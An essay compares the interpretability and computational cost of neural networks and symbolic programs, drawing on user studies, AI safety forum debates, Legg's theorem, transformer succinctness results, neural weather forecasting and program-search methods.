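A is p of B   if  A is p1 of someone who is p of B
A is p1 of B  if  A is the father of B
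A is p1 of B  if  A is the mother of B
```

The helper p1 means "parent", and p means "ancestor", since A is an ancestor of B if A is a parent of B or of one of B's ancestors. The researchers always named the main relation p to hide its meaning. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", and others saw q1 and q2 instead. Each student got two of the four programs with the helper and the other two without it. They answered seven questions about each program, such as whether the relation held between two particular people, and tried to give p a meaningful name.

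| Hidden relation | Students who named it correctly | Mean score out of 7, correct name | Mean score out of 7, wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who found the right name answered more questions correctly every time. This doesn't prove that the name helped, because stronger students may be better at both tasks. But in a pilot study with 16 computer science students, some named the relations before answering the questions, without being told to. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that unnamed parts make a program harder to understand, beyond the difficulty caused by its complexity. The ancestor program is short but got the lowest scores, probably because its definition refers to itself.

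The second experiment is the best evidence here in favour of explicit programs. A learning system called Metagol learned a rule from examples. People could not work out the relation from examples, but they could apply Metagol's rule correctly once they had read it. They would be unlikely to learn anything from a table of weights with the same behaviour. Still, these were small rules, and applying a correct rule is easier than noticing that a rule is wrong.

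### Whether readers catch mistakes

A reader who can follow a model is not necessarily better at noticing its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. They saw models that made identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible.

As expected, people who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at simulating its predictions. But they were no better at following the model when they should have. When it made a sizable mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh suggests they had too much information to deal with. So a program can become easier to simulate, which is what most people seem to mean by "transparent", while people become worse at catching its errors.

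Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, studied a more demanding kind of checking. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating how a system must behave over time. For example, a formula can require a robot's height to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Researchers often describe such specifications as interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers on temporal logic that made claims of this kind, and none had tested those claims on anyone but the paper's own authors.

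The 62 adult participants included members of research groups in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to avoid the red players, reach a flag and bring it home. For each specification, they decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees.

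Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to say "valid", and were right more often than not about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues think participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without considering all the other plans.

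The 13 people who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but their scores varied widely and they were just as confident when they were wrong. Most participants preferred the English version, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem. The complexity of the specification had no significant effect either, though all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

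The task was new to everyone, and real inspectors would have more practice and more at stake. A specification also differs from a program because it describes every permitted run at once and gives no steps to follow. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people checked a single run against a formula, and found higher accuracy, although those participants had training and only two answers to choose from. People therefore seem able to trace one run reasonably well. Being sure about all possible runs is much harder, and for programs this is usually done by formal proof.

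### Names and what they refer to

All these tests used models or rules that fit on a page. The dispute about larger systems is mostly theoretical, and much of it took place on online forums about AI safety.

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that the apparent clarity of symbolic models comes from their labels. His example is a diagram of causes in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them, and the same diagram could describe how temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. If the labels were random strings, the reader would have to work out what each variable stands for, just as a researcher has to work out what a neuron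 responds to.

A label can also be wrong, since calling a variable "tree" doesn't guarantee that it tracks trees. Wentworth later applied this point to large handwritten programs, where many ordinary bugs arise because variables no longer match what their names suggest. He thinks it may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because nobody can mistake their unlabelled units for something they understand.

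The experiment on family relationships partly supports him, since anonymous names made programs harder to understand. But most students who saw only the names q1 and q2 still described the programs in terms of family relationships, because the programs were short and their structure contained many clues. Removing meaningful names therefore doesn't make a small program as obscure as a trained network.

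Some commenters on Wentworth's post made a similar point about structure. One argued that researchers would consider it great progress to discover that a neural network was carrying out a known method of reasoning over a large diagram of probabilities, even if they couldn't interpret the diagram. Anyone who builds such a system directly knows which method it uses from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this argument. Another commenter thought the important word in "deep learning" was "learning". People can understand a network if they choose the meaning of every unit themselves, as with the hand-built adder, and most systems considered readable did not learn their structure from data.

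A researcher in probabilistic programming, which represents uncertain knowledge as programs, was more hopeful about learned programs. People who build systems that learn programs usually design the set of possible programs so that its parts make sense to humans. The same side of the discussion gave examples of huge symbolic models that people can understand in parts, even if no one person understands the whole. These included the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing images, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator.

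Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought his title went too far. Suppose a probabilistic program needs far fewer unlabelled parameters for a task than a neural network does. If the program needs 5 and the network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If the program needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, the program may still be easier to understand in some sense, but people can't understand either.

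Byrnes expects a general AI system to be in the second situation. Its model of the world would have to include everything from the colour of tyres to when a particular inequality might help in a proof, and the model could be a billion times more complicated than today's learned programs. He also doubts that anyone could automatically give good English names to a great physicist's intuitions.

Unity and RenderMan show that people can organise a very large program so that others can read it in parts. But people designed these programs to be read this way, and readers have documentation and colleagues to consult. The reply that lists these examples describes automatic program learning as being in its infancy, and it is still an open question whether a learned program of that size would have equally clear parts.

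### Whether matrices are to blame

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn goes further than Wentworth. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), he makes a four-part case that the large blocks of numbers in neural networks may be the most readable route to general intelligence that anyone will find.

1a3orn first argues that general intelligence probably requires a massive number of simple connected units. Evolution produced intelligent animals by giving them more neurons, and programmers spent decades on specialised systems for vision, speech and translation before networks overtook those systems. 1a3orn admits that this isn't proof. It is a reasonable inference from the failure of other approaches, but it is little evidence about whether someone could later turn the resulting network into a program.

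If such units are necessary, he continues, matrices are the easiest kind to study. Brain cells fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one connection in living tissue takes a lot of work. In a digital network, the layers run in a fixed order, and anyone with the file can read and copy all the weights. This is convincing as a comparison with brains and analogue hardware, but he doesn't compare matrices with programs, which he has already set aside.

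He next argues that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. A model that predicts all human text has to represent nearly everything people write about, so any model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret at first, whatever its form. This must be partly right, because the facts have to be stored somewhere. But the much smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse transformers suggest that form matters too. Those models also consist of matrices, so the result supports 1a3orn's view that matrices can be readable.

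Finally, he compares people who call networks inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who gives up on tables of planetary positions just before Kepler uses them to discover his laws. He argues that mystery is a fact about the observer. That is a good reason not to give up on networks, but it applies equally to every other representation, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### A symbolic model of the world

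Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, thinks a better alternative is possible. His *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes a process that would turn large amounts of data into a model of the world written in a symbolic language. Understanding the model would be like learning a vast codebase and a new area of physics from a textbook, and its hierarchy would let readers quickly find the part they need. The proposal is a plan for research, and he describes one of its three main subproblems as almost untouched.

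Ruthenis notes that people can hold only a few things in mind at once but still understand very complicated subjects by breaking them into parts. A biologist explains a body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues and tissues in terms of cells. Each step is simple for someone who already knows the earlier ones. Ruthenis infers that the world's structure allows this, and therefore that a readable model of the world must exist.

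He would use compression to find this model. The shortest complete description of a large dataset should state whatever many parts have in common only once, at a higher level. To keep the result readable, he would measure length in a language that people already know, such as Python. If another language were better suited to describing the world, the process could define it, but only in Python and as briefly as possible. A neural network would be a long definition, because every weight would add to the length.

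He also responds to the long history of disappointing symbolic learning systems, which he thinks failed because it is hard to search through symbolic structures step by step. His process only has to end with a symbolic structure, and could use something like a neural network to find it.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that shorter programs are more readable. Ruthenis himself expects some "code-golfing", meaning tricks that make a program shorter but harder to follow, and hopes that engineering can reduce it. Muggleton and colleagues tested a small version of the same idea. The great-grandparent program needs eight rules without the "parent" helper and three with it. The shorter version led to better scores in only one condition, and that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Removing repetition also makes many parts of a program share the same piece, which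 can make that piece harder to name.

### Legg's theorem

One reader objected to Ruthenis's plan on mathematical grounds, citing Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The paper's main theorem is that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

The theorem is about endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. It "learns" a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. It may use unlimited time and memory. Legg proves:

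If a predictor p learns every sequence ω with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c.

Here c is a fixed constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor p always gets wrong, by repeatedly running p and adding the opposite of its guess to the sequence. For example, if p first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A program that generates the sequence this way needs only a few more bits than p. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. If p learns every sequence up to complexity n, the sequence it fails on must have a complexity above n, so p must be nearly that complex too.

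This bound is almost tight, because Legg shows that a predictor of slightly more than n bits can learn all sequences up to complexity n. He also proves that for large enough n, nobody can prove in a given consistent formal system that any particular predictor has this ability, even though such predictors exist. He estimates that this limit begins around n = 1,000. It applies only to this very general ability and doesn't rule out proving narrower facts about a program.

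The theorem shows that no short program can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. This limit applies to neural networks as well as symbolic programs, because a network that runs on a computer is also a program.

It has less bearing on sequences that anyone could generate in practice. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program writes the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, keeps those that match the sequence so far and uses the first of them to predict the next bit. Sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore extremely slow to compute.

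This short predictor is no use in practice, since after only 100 bits it would need more than 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. A reader can understand its method from a short description but could never work through a single prediction, so a program can be transparent in one sense and not in the other. Legg notes that the theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes running time or memory, so the bound also applies to predictors that are short but slow.

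Ruthenis replied that a long program could still be usable if it had clear parts. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can use it because they look up one article at a time. This answers the objection, because the theorem sets a minimum length but doesn't limit how well the program can be organised. But people wrote Wikipedia's articles for other people to read and chose a title for each one. Ruthenis's process would have to find equally useful divisions automatically, and readers would still have to check that each part does what its name suggests.

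## The cost of running and storing a procedure

Minsky's complaint that networks are "computationally massive" is easier to check today than it was in 1990, because anyone can estimate how many operations a language model uses to compute a sum and compare that with the number a program uses.

### Operations per token

In a transformer, almost every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, so a token costs about two operations per weight. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* applies this rule to "active" weights only. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the weights into blocks and runs only a few of the blocks for any one token. For its Mistral Large 4, Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters (another word for weights) out of 1.05 trillion. One output token therefore costs:

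2 × 52 billion ≈ 10¹¹ operations

Suppose this model adds two ten-digit numbers and writes one digit per token. Writing the answer, which has up to eleven digits, takes about 1.1 × 10¹² operations, in addition to those needed to read the question. An ordinary processor adds the same numbers with one instruction. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, a dollar still buys about 43,000 of these answers, so few users would notice the expense.

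The rule of two leaves out attention, which costs more as the text gets longer. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings with language models, gives a fuller formula for generating n tokens after an input of T tokens:

operations = 2pn + 4Ld(nT + n(n − 1)/2) + 2dVn

Here p is the number of weights in the layers, L the number of layers, d the length of the list of numbers at each position, and V the size of the vocabulary. The middle term is the computation for attention. For a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers, attention adds about 2% to the computation for a token after 1,000 tokens of text, and it exceeds the first term after about 53,000 tokens.

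Counting operations can also understate the cost, because a chip has to fetch the weights from memory before it can use them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the simplest case, a short text on a single chip:

time per token = max(sN / B, 2Nb / C)

An Nvidia H100 chip reads roughly 3 × 10¹² bytes and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. For a model with 8 billion two-byte weights, reading the weights takes about 5.3 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one request takes 0.016 milliseconds. The chip would need to handle about 330 requests together to spend as long calculating as reading. Companies that serve many users can share each reading of the weights among many requests, but someone running the model alone needs a full reading for a single request.

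Storage differs even more than running time. At one byte per weight, Mistral Large 4 fills about a terabyte, and all of it must be available even though each token uses only 5% of it. The Python adder takes a few hundred bytes of text. The hand-built cell's eighteen numbers would fit in 36 bytes.

### How much of this is due to the neural form

The hand-built cell is also a network, but not a general one, so we can use it to separate the computation added by using a network from the computation added by making that network general. Ten-digit numbers fit in 34 binary places. The cell performs 31 operations per place, counting additions and relus as well as multiplications, which makes about 1,050 for the whole sum. The Python program performs seven per place, or 238 in total.

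| Method | Operations for one ten-digit sum |
|---|---|
| Processor's add instruction | 1 |
| Python program, one bit at a time | 238 |
| Hand-built cell | about 1,050 |
| Mistral Large 4, eleven output tokens | about 1.1 × 10¹² |

The table's rows count different things. The processor's single instruction triggers a circuit that performs much the same logic as the Python program, but for all places at once. A multiplication takes hundreds of logical operations in hardware, so the cell needs more computation relative to the program than the table suggests. Even so, the neural form accounts for a factor of at most about a thousand relative to one instruction. The remaining factor of about a billion comes from using a model that can also translate Portuguese and write code.

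Addition also takes few parameters in a transformer that works in decimal digits, as language models do, rather than a recurrent cell designed for binary numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. It began when he asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train one, and they produced models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters respectively. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and the smallest with hand-set weights had 10, and both got every test sum right.

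These counts make the winning models look somewhat smaller than they are. The contest counts a number once, however often the model reuses it, and doesn't count a fixed code for positions, which some entrants tuned to line up the digits. Part of the procedure is therefore in the design rather than in the ten numbers. But even the first model, with 6,080 parameters, needs only roughly 10⁵ operations per sum, about ten million times fewer than Mistral Large 4.

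Generality slows programs down too. When Python adds two numbers, its interpreter first checks what kind of objects they are, which takes many more machine instructions than the addition. This overhead is far smaller than a language model's, but no program does a language model's whole job, so there is no way to measure how much extra compute the neural form needs at that scale. A mixture-of-experts design avoids some of the waste by using only some of the model's weights for each token. If Mistral Large 4 used all its weights, each token would take twenty times as much compute.

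### Fixed depth and loops

The language model spends about the same effort on a comma as on the hardest digit of a sum. A program can do more work when the input needs it. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a short example:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    while b > 0:
        a, b = b, a % b     # a % b is the remainder of a / b
    return a
```

Given 1071 and 462, the loop in Euclid's algorithm runs three times. The pair becomes (462, 147), then (147, 21), then (21, 0), so the greatest common divisor is 21. For the much smaller pair 89 and 55, the loop runs nine times. The number of digits alone therefore doesn't determine how many times the loop will run.

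A transformer that answers immediately has to send both pairs through the same fixed stack of layers. If it used one layer for each division, an 80-layer model would fail on some pairs of 17-digit numbers, which need 81 divisions. A shortcut could avoid this. Attention provides one for the carry in addition, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for greatest common divisors. An RNN does a fixed amount of work per input symbol, so it takes more steps on a longer input but not on a harder input of the same length.

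Language models get around the limit by writing intermediate steps. After each token, the model runs again with that token added to its input. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts the sequential depth as one pass through the layers to read the prompt plus one for each token generated. A model with 80 layers that writes 500 tokens runs about 40,000 layers in sequence. If it writes "462, 147" and then "147, 21", the text stores the values of the variables a and b, and the model ends the loop by writing the answer.

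The small adding transformers depend on the same method. The contest rules forbid outside code from passing the carry along, so a model has to compute it from the digits it has already written. Suppose the model writes the lowest digit first and the two input digits at some place are 4 and 5. It writes 9 if no carry came in and 0 if one did. At the next place, it uses that 0 to determine that it must add a carry there too.

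A model that loops by writing out each step uses a lot of computation. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports that Maximilian Dauner and Gudrun Socher of Munich University of Applied Sciences tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Models that reason step by step used an average of 543.5 tokens per question, compared with 37.7 for standard models. At Mistral Large 4's rate of operations per token, those averages would require about 5.7 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹² operations, respectively.

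A tool call lets the model run the loop in an ordinary program. This saves no computation on a single sum, because writing the request to a calculator takes more tokens than writing the answer, though the calculator won't make a mistake. It does save computation on long calculations. For a million ten-digit sums, the model would use about 10¹⁸ operations to write every answer itself, but only about 10¹³ to write a hundred tokens of code that does the additions. The processor's work on the additions is negligible by comparison.

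### Where transformers are the shorter description

So far the network has been the larger form, but for some procedures it is provably smaller than at least some symbolic forms. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) compares how long a description each form needs for the same task, which is always to accept or reject strings of symbols. The size of a description is the number of bits in its shortest encoding. The transformers in the paper use "unique hard attention", in which each position copies information from exactly one other position.

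They prove that there is a series of tasks, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with these sizes:

| Form | Smallest description of task n |
|---|---|
| Transformer | at most polynomial in n |
| Formula in linear temporal logic | at least exponential in n |
| RNN with fixed precision | at least exponential in n |
| Finite-state machine | at least proportional to 2^(2ⁿ) |

(Linear temporal logic states rules about the order of symbols, such as "every b comes straight after an a".)

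The proof uses strings that list every number of a given bit length in order, with a letter after each number and a marker between entries. With four-bit numbers, such a string could start 0000a#0001b#0010a# and continue up to 1111. At each marker, a transformer only needs to find the previous marker and confirm that the number went up by one. This check is hardly longer to describe for 20-bit numbers, but the shortest acceptable string then has about 23 million symbols. A finite-state machine that accepts at least one string must accept one with fewer symbols than the machine has states, because the shortest path to an accepting state never visits a state twice. A machine for the 20-bit task therefore needs more than 23 million states.

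Bergsträßer and colleagues get the second exponential by stacking such lists in rows. Attention can find the last place where the same number appeared, which is the same column in the row above, so the transformer can check each row against the one before. This lets it check every step of a computer with 2ⁿ memory cells as it counts from zero to the largest number those cells can hold.

Any formula in the logic also converts into a transformer that is at most polynomially larger. But no transformer of this kind can tell whether a string of a's has even length for strings of every length, while an RNN or a finite-state machine with two states can.

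The theorem is about the length of descriptions, not the computation and memory needed to use them. On the string of 23 million symbols, the transformer has to keep a list of numbers for every position and, if it scores every earlier position, makes over 10¹⁴ comparisons. The finite-state machine only has to store its current state, which takes 25 bits.

The theorem shows that transformers are more compact than certain restricted symbolic forms, which cannot look back at an arbitrary earlier part of the string. It does not show that transformers are more compact than programs in general. A few lines of Python could check that the numbers go up by one. Bergsträßer and colleagues themselves prove the result by writing a short program in B-RASP, a small language designed to match these transformers, and then translating it into weights.

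Compactness can also make a procedure harder to check, because a short description can produce a huge amount of behaviour that the checker may have to work through. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string at all, or whether two of them accept the same strings, is EXPSPACE-complete. Any method that always gives the right answer therefore needs, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. For deterministic finite-state machines, both questions can be answered in polynomial time.

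It isn't known how far this applies to real language models, which use softmax attention and so blend information from many positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compact those models are with fixed precision, and whether training would produce such compact transformers.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting gives practical evidence that a network can use less energy to run than a program. The traditional method uses a numerical solver, a large program that divides the atmosphere into a grid and applies the equations of physics in small time steps. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, or ECMWF (2025), began running a neural model called AIFS alongside its solver in February 2025. It reported that AIFS used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast and did better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, with gains of up to 20%. In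 July 2025, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes, and again reported that it used about 1,000 times less energy. ECMWF (2026) lists second versions of both as operational from 12 May 2026.

Matthew Chantry (2025), who leads the centre's machine-learning strategy, gave the cost per forecast in the billing units of its computer system as 180,000 for the solver and 0.3 for the network. The solver therefore uses 600,000 times as many units, but billing units don't measure energy, and his own figure for the energy ratio is also about 1,000. The time per forecast fell only from about 30 minutes to 3. The solver runs on roughly a thousand processors, according to *AIFS* (2024), while the network runs on a single graphics chip.

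Much of the saving probably comes from skipping intermediate steps. AIFS predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. A solver must take much shorter steps to keep the calculation stable, even when nobody needs the intermediate results. AIFS is also built for a single task, unlike a language model doing a sum.

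Part of the network's advantage may come from its coarser grid. In the version with 51 forecasts, the network's grid points are 31 kilometres apart and the solver's are 9, so the network has about one-twelfth as many points. A solver on the coarser grid could also take longer time steps, and the two changes together might cut its computation by a factor of about 40. If ECMWF's figure of 1,000 compares the systems at those two resolutions, this adjustment would reduce the network's advantage to a factor of about 25. ECMWF calls the physics-based system "indispensable" for high-resolution forecasts and for interactions between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system.

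Neural weather models use less energy than physics-based ones even when training is counted. Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026), in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, collected published figures and estimated that, over a year of use, neural models consume between 21 and 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based model. Training a neural model takes far more energy than running a single physics-based forecast, but the energy saved on each forecast soon makes up for it.

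Producing the training data took more computing. AIFS learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with a physical model. Chantry puts the computing used to make it at 15 billion billing units, as much as about 83,000 of the solver's forecasts. It would be unfair to count all of that against AIFS, since ERA5 has many other uses and ECMWF only had to make it once. But AIFS still depends on a physics-based system every day, because each forecast starts from that system's estimate of the current weather, which it produces from observations.

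## The cost of finding a procedure

ECMWF used gradient descent to find the weights of AIFS, its neural weather model. Finding a program that fits data is usually much harder. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues write in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024) that gradients make it possible to train networks of any complexity, but that no equally effective method exists for programs.

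### Gradual and sudden changes

A simple model of learning from reward shows the difference. An animal expects a reward v from some action, receives r and revises its expectation:

```python
v = v + alpha * (r - v)
```

If v is 0.5, r is 1 and the learning rate alpha is 0.3, the new v is 0.65. Raising alpha slightly, to 0.31, raises the new v slightly, to 0.655, so gradient descent can tune alpha just as it tunes a network's weights. One backward pass computes the gradient for all of a network's weights, so the method still works with billions of them.

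Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign turns 0.65 into 0.35 and, as with the xor in the binary adder, there is nothing in between to try. Program search therefore has to test separate candidates, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the program. Suppose a program has ten slots and each can hold any of 30 primitives (basic instructions, variables and constants). The number of candidates is:

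30¹⁰ ≈ 5.9 × 10¹⁴

Testing every candidate at a million per second would take about 19 years. Adding an eleventh slot would raise this to 560 years, and doubling the primitives to 60 with ten slots would raise it to about 19,000. A good search can skip the many candidates that are meaningless or do the same thing as others, but it will still become too slow as slots or primitives are added.

Picking out a short program can require very little data, so the difficulty is in the computation. If each yes-or-no fact about the correct answers ruled out half of the remaining candidates, about 49 facts would single out one program from 5.9 × 10¹⁴.

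### Learning a language from ten strings

Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, tested how few examples a program learner needs. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with equal numbers of a's and b's. The learner saw only valid strings and had to find a program that generates the whole language. Its primitives included joining strings, taking the first character, tossing a weighted coin and calling a function again from inside itself. For this language, it found a program equivalent to:

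```python
def F():
    if flip(1/3):               # true one time in three
        return "a" + "b"
    return "a" + F() + "b"
```

The program produces ab with probability 1/3, aabb with probability 2/9 and aaabbb with probability 4/27.

The learner prefers programs that are short and make the observed strings probable. Suppose it has seen each of those three strings once. A rival program might produce strings of the same lengths but choose each letter by a fair coin toss. The three strings have 12 letters in total, so the rival makes them 2¹², or 4,096, times less probable. A few examples can therefore outweigh a strong preference for a simpler rival.

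Yang and Piantadosi also gave partial credit to programs that nearly match the data. A program that generates a, aa and aaa never produces ab, aab or aaab, so strict scoring would give it zero. Their scoring assumes that noise may have cut off the end of a string and added other letters, so the program gets a low score instead, and the search can improve on it.

In tests on 56 simple languages, the learner often needed fewer than ten strings when it succeeded. For the language of a's, then b's, then c's in equal numbers, it was almost perfect after about 10 strings, while a learner that only memorised strings took about 100,000 to do as well. A small English-like grammar with nested clauses took a few hundred strings. The learner also learned "any number of a's" more easily than "one, two or three a's", because the infinite language has the shorter program.

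The program learner had trouble with the language of strings that contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, which is awkward to express with its primitives. Memorisation is also a weak baseline. These results show that program learning can need very little data, but they don't show how much data a neural network would need to learn the same languages.

### Human rule learning

Rule and colleagues compared several program learners with people. They wrote 100 rules for turning one list of numbers into another and tested almost 400 participants. In each trial, a participant saw an input list, typed a prediction and then saw the correct output. Here is an easy rule:

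[1, 3, 9, 7] → [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]

Nearly all participants needed three examples or fewer to learn to repeat each number. About half never learned a harder rule, which returns the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. Average accuracy was 52% across all rules and ranged from 4% to 87% for individual rules. Programming experience made little difference. Participants with none averaged 49%, and those with substantial academic or professional experience averaged 53%.

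| Learner | How it searches | Result with a large search budget |
|---|---|---|
| MPL | Makes random changes to programs that can revise programs | Similar to people |
| Fleet | Makes random changes to ordinary programs | Similar to people |
| Codex | Samples Python programs from a language model | About the 25th percentile of people |
| RobustFill | Samples programs from a smaller neural network | At or below the 25th percentile |
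| Enumerate and Metagol | Try all candidates systematically | At or below the 25th percentile |

(Fleet is the software that Yang and Piantadosi developed. Codex here is OpenAI's 2021 language model, which is far weaker than the later coding agent of the same name.)

MPL, the researchers' own system, adds "metaprimitives", which are operations that transform a program. For the repetition rule, it first stores the examples as they are. A second operation breaks each example into smaller steps:

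F[1, 3, 9, 7] = [1, 1] followed by F[3, 9, 7]

F[3, 9, 7] = [3, 3] followed by F[9, 7]

A third operation lines these up, keeps what they have in common and puts variables where they differ:

F[x, rest] = [x, x] followed by F[rest]

MPL therefore gets most of the program from the examples, whereas a search over ordinary primitives must find the same structure by chance. Fleet can also find any program that MPL can, so they differ in how quickly they find it. With 500,000 search steps per trial, both did about as well as people. With 5,000, Fleet learned far fewer rules, while MPL kept at least 84% of its performance at 500,000 steps. On average, the best program MPL found in 5,000 steps scored higher than the best one Fleet found in 5 million.

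Even with 20 steps per trial, MPL's learning rate was within the range of the human participants. The small number of steps matters because people don't have time for a long search. About three quarters of responses took less than 30 seconds, which allows at most 30 to 60 steps if each takes between half a second and a second.

However, the researchers chose the metaprimitives by hand and built the benchmark mostly from rules where these metaprimitives would be useful. MPL did badly when it had no suitable metaprimitive. It never made a correct prediction for finding the largest number, adding up a list or reversing it, although people averaged well over 50% on all three. A search can take little computation if someone has already supplied the right steps, but supplying them for every kind of problem is hard.

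### Language models as guides

A language model can supply useful steps for many kinds of problem, because it has learned from a huge amount of code written by people. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, was an early system that used a language model this way. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, came out in 2025. The search is a loop:

1. The system puts some of its best programs so far into a prompt, along with a description of the problem.
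2. The language model proposes an edit to one of them. The prompt may suggest a strategy, such as combining the strengths of several programs.
3. A scorer runs the edited program and gives it a number.
4. The system saves the result, and programs with higher scores are more likely to be starting points for later edits.

Most of the edits can be bad, because checking each one takes only a test. But the method then depends on the automatic test. AIwire (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where the solution is an algorithm and the user supplies such a test. One of its early successes was a better method for scheduling work in Google's data centres, where schedules are easy to score.

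If a program contains adjustable numbers such as alpha, the scorer can fit them by gradient descent before evaluating the program. The language model then only has to find the structure, such as whether the line needs a plus or a minus.

Even a very short search can be useful if it is well guided. In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) asked openly available language models to write Python programs that explain human behaviour in four psychology experiments. Each language model proposed three programs per round for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated this five times, producing about 150 candidates per model for each experiment. The search took at most eight hours per experiment on four Nvidia A100 chips, and the best programs matched or beat the best published cognitive models.

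In one experiment, people chose between two options described by four features, each with a known validity (how reliable a guide it is). The winning program multiplies each feature by its validity and by a discount that depends on its place in the list. Every feature counts according to its validity when the discount is 1, and only the first feature counts when it is 0. The program can describe both people who weigh every feature and people who look at only one by fitting a single number, whereas the best published model fits four weights. On a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, the program scored 39.4 and the published model 52.0, where lower is better.

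The guide's background knowledge also helps. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts describing the data and suggesting a standard type of learning model led to better programs than uninformative prompts.

Researchers have since used this kind of search more widely. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve to write readable models of how people and language models play strategic games. *auto-psych* (2026) describes agents that run experiments and propose models to explain the results. In three runs, the agents discovered models that predicted data from the other runs better than the starting models did, although one was only slightly better.

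### Networks with one to four units

Networks and programs can also be compared directly on behavioural data. In a typical experiment, called a bandit task after the slot machine, a person or animal chooses repeatedly between options whose rewards change over time. A model receives the past choices and rewards and predicts the next choice. Most of psychologists' hand-made models extend the one-line learning rule above.

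*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fitted very small RNNs to the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice, and compared them with more than 30 hand-made models. The RNNs made the best predictions in every animal dataset. Predictions stopped improving beyond two units for monkeys learning which of two actions brought more reward, and beyond four units for mice in a more complicated task.

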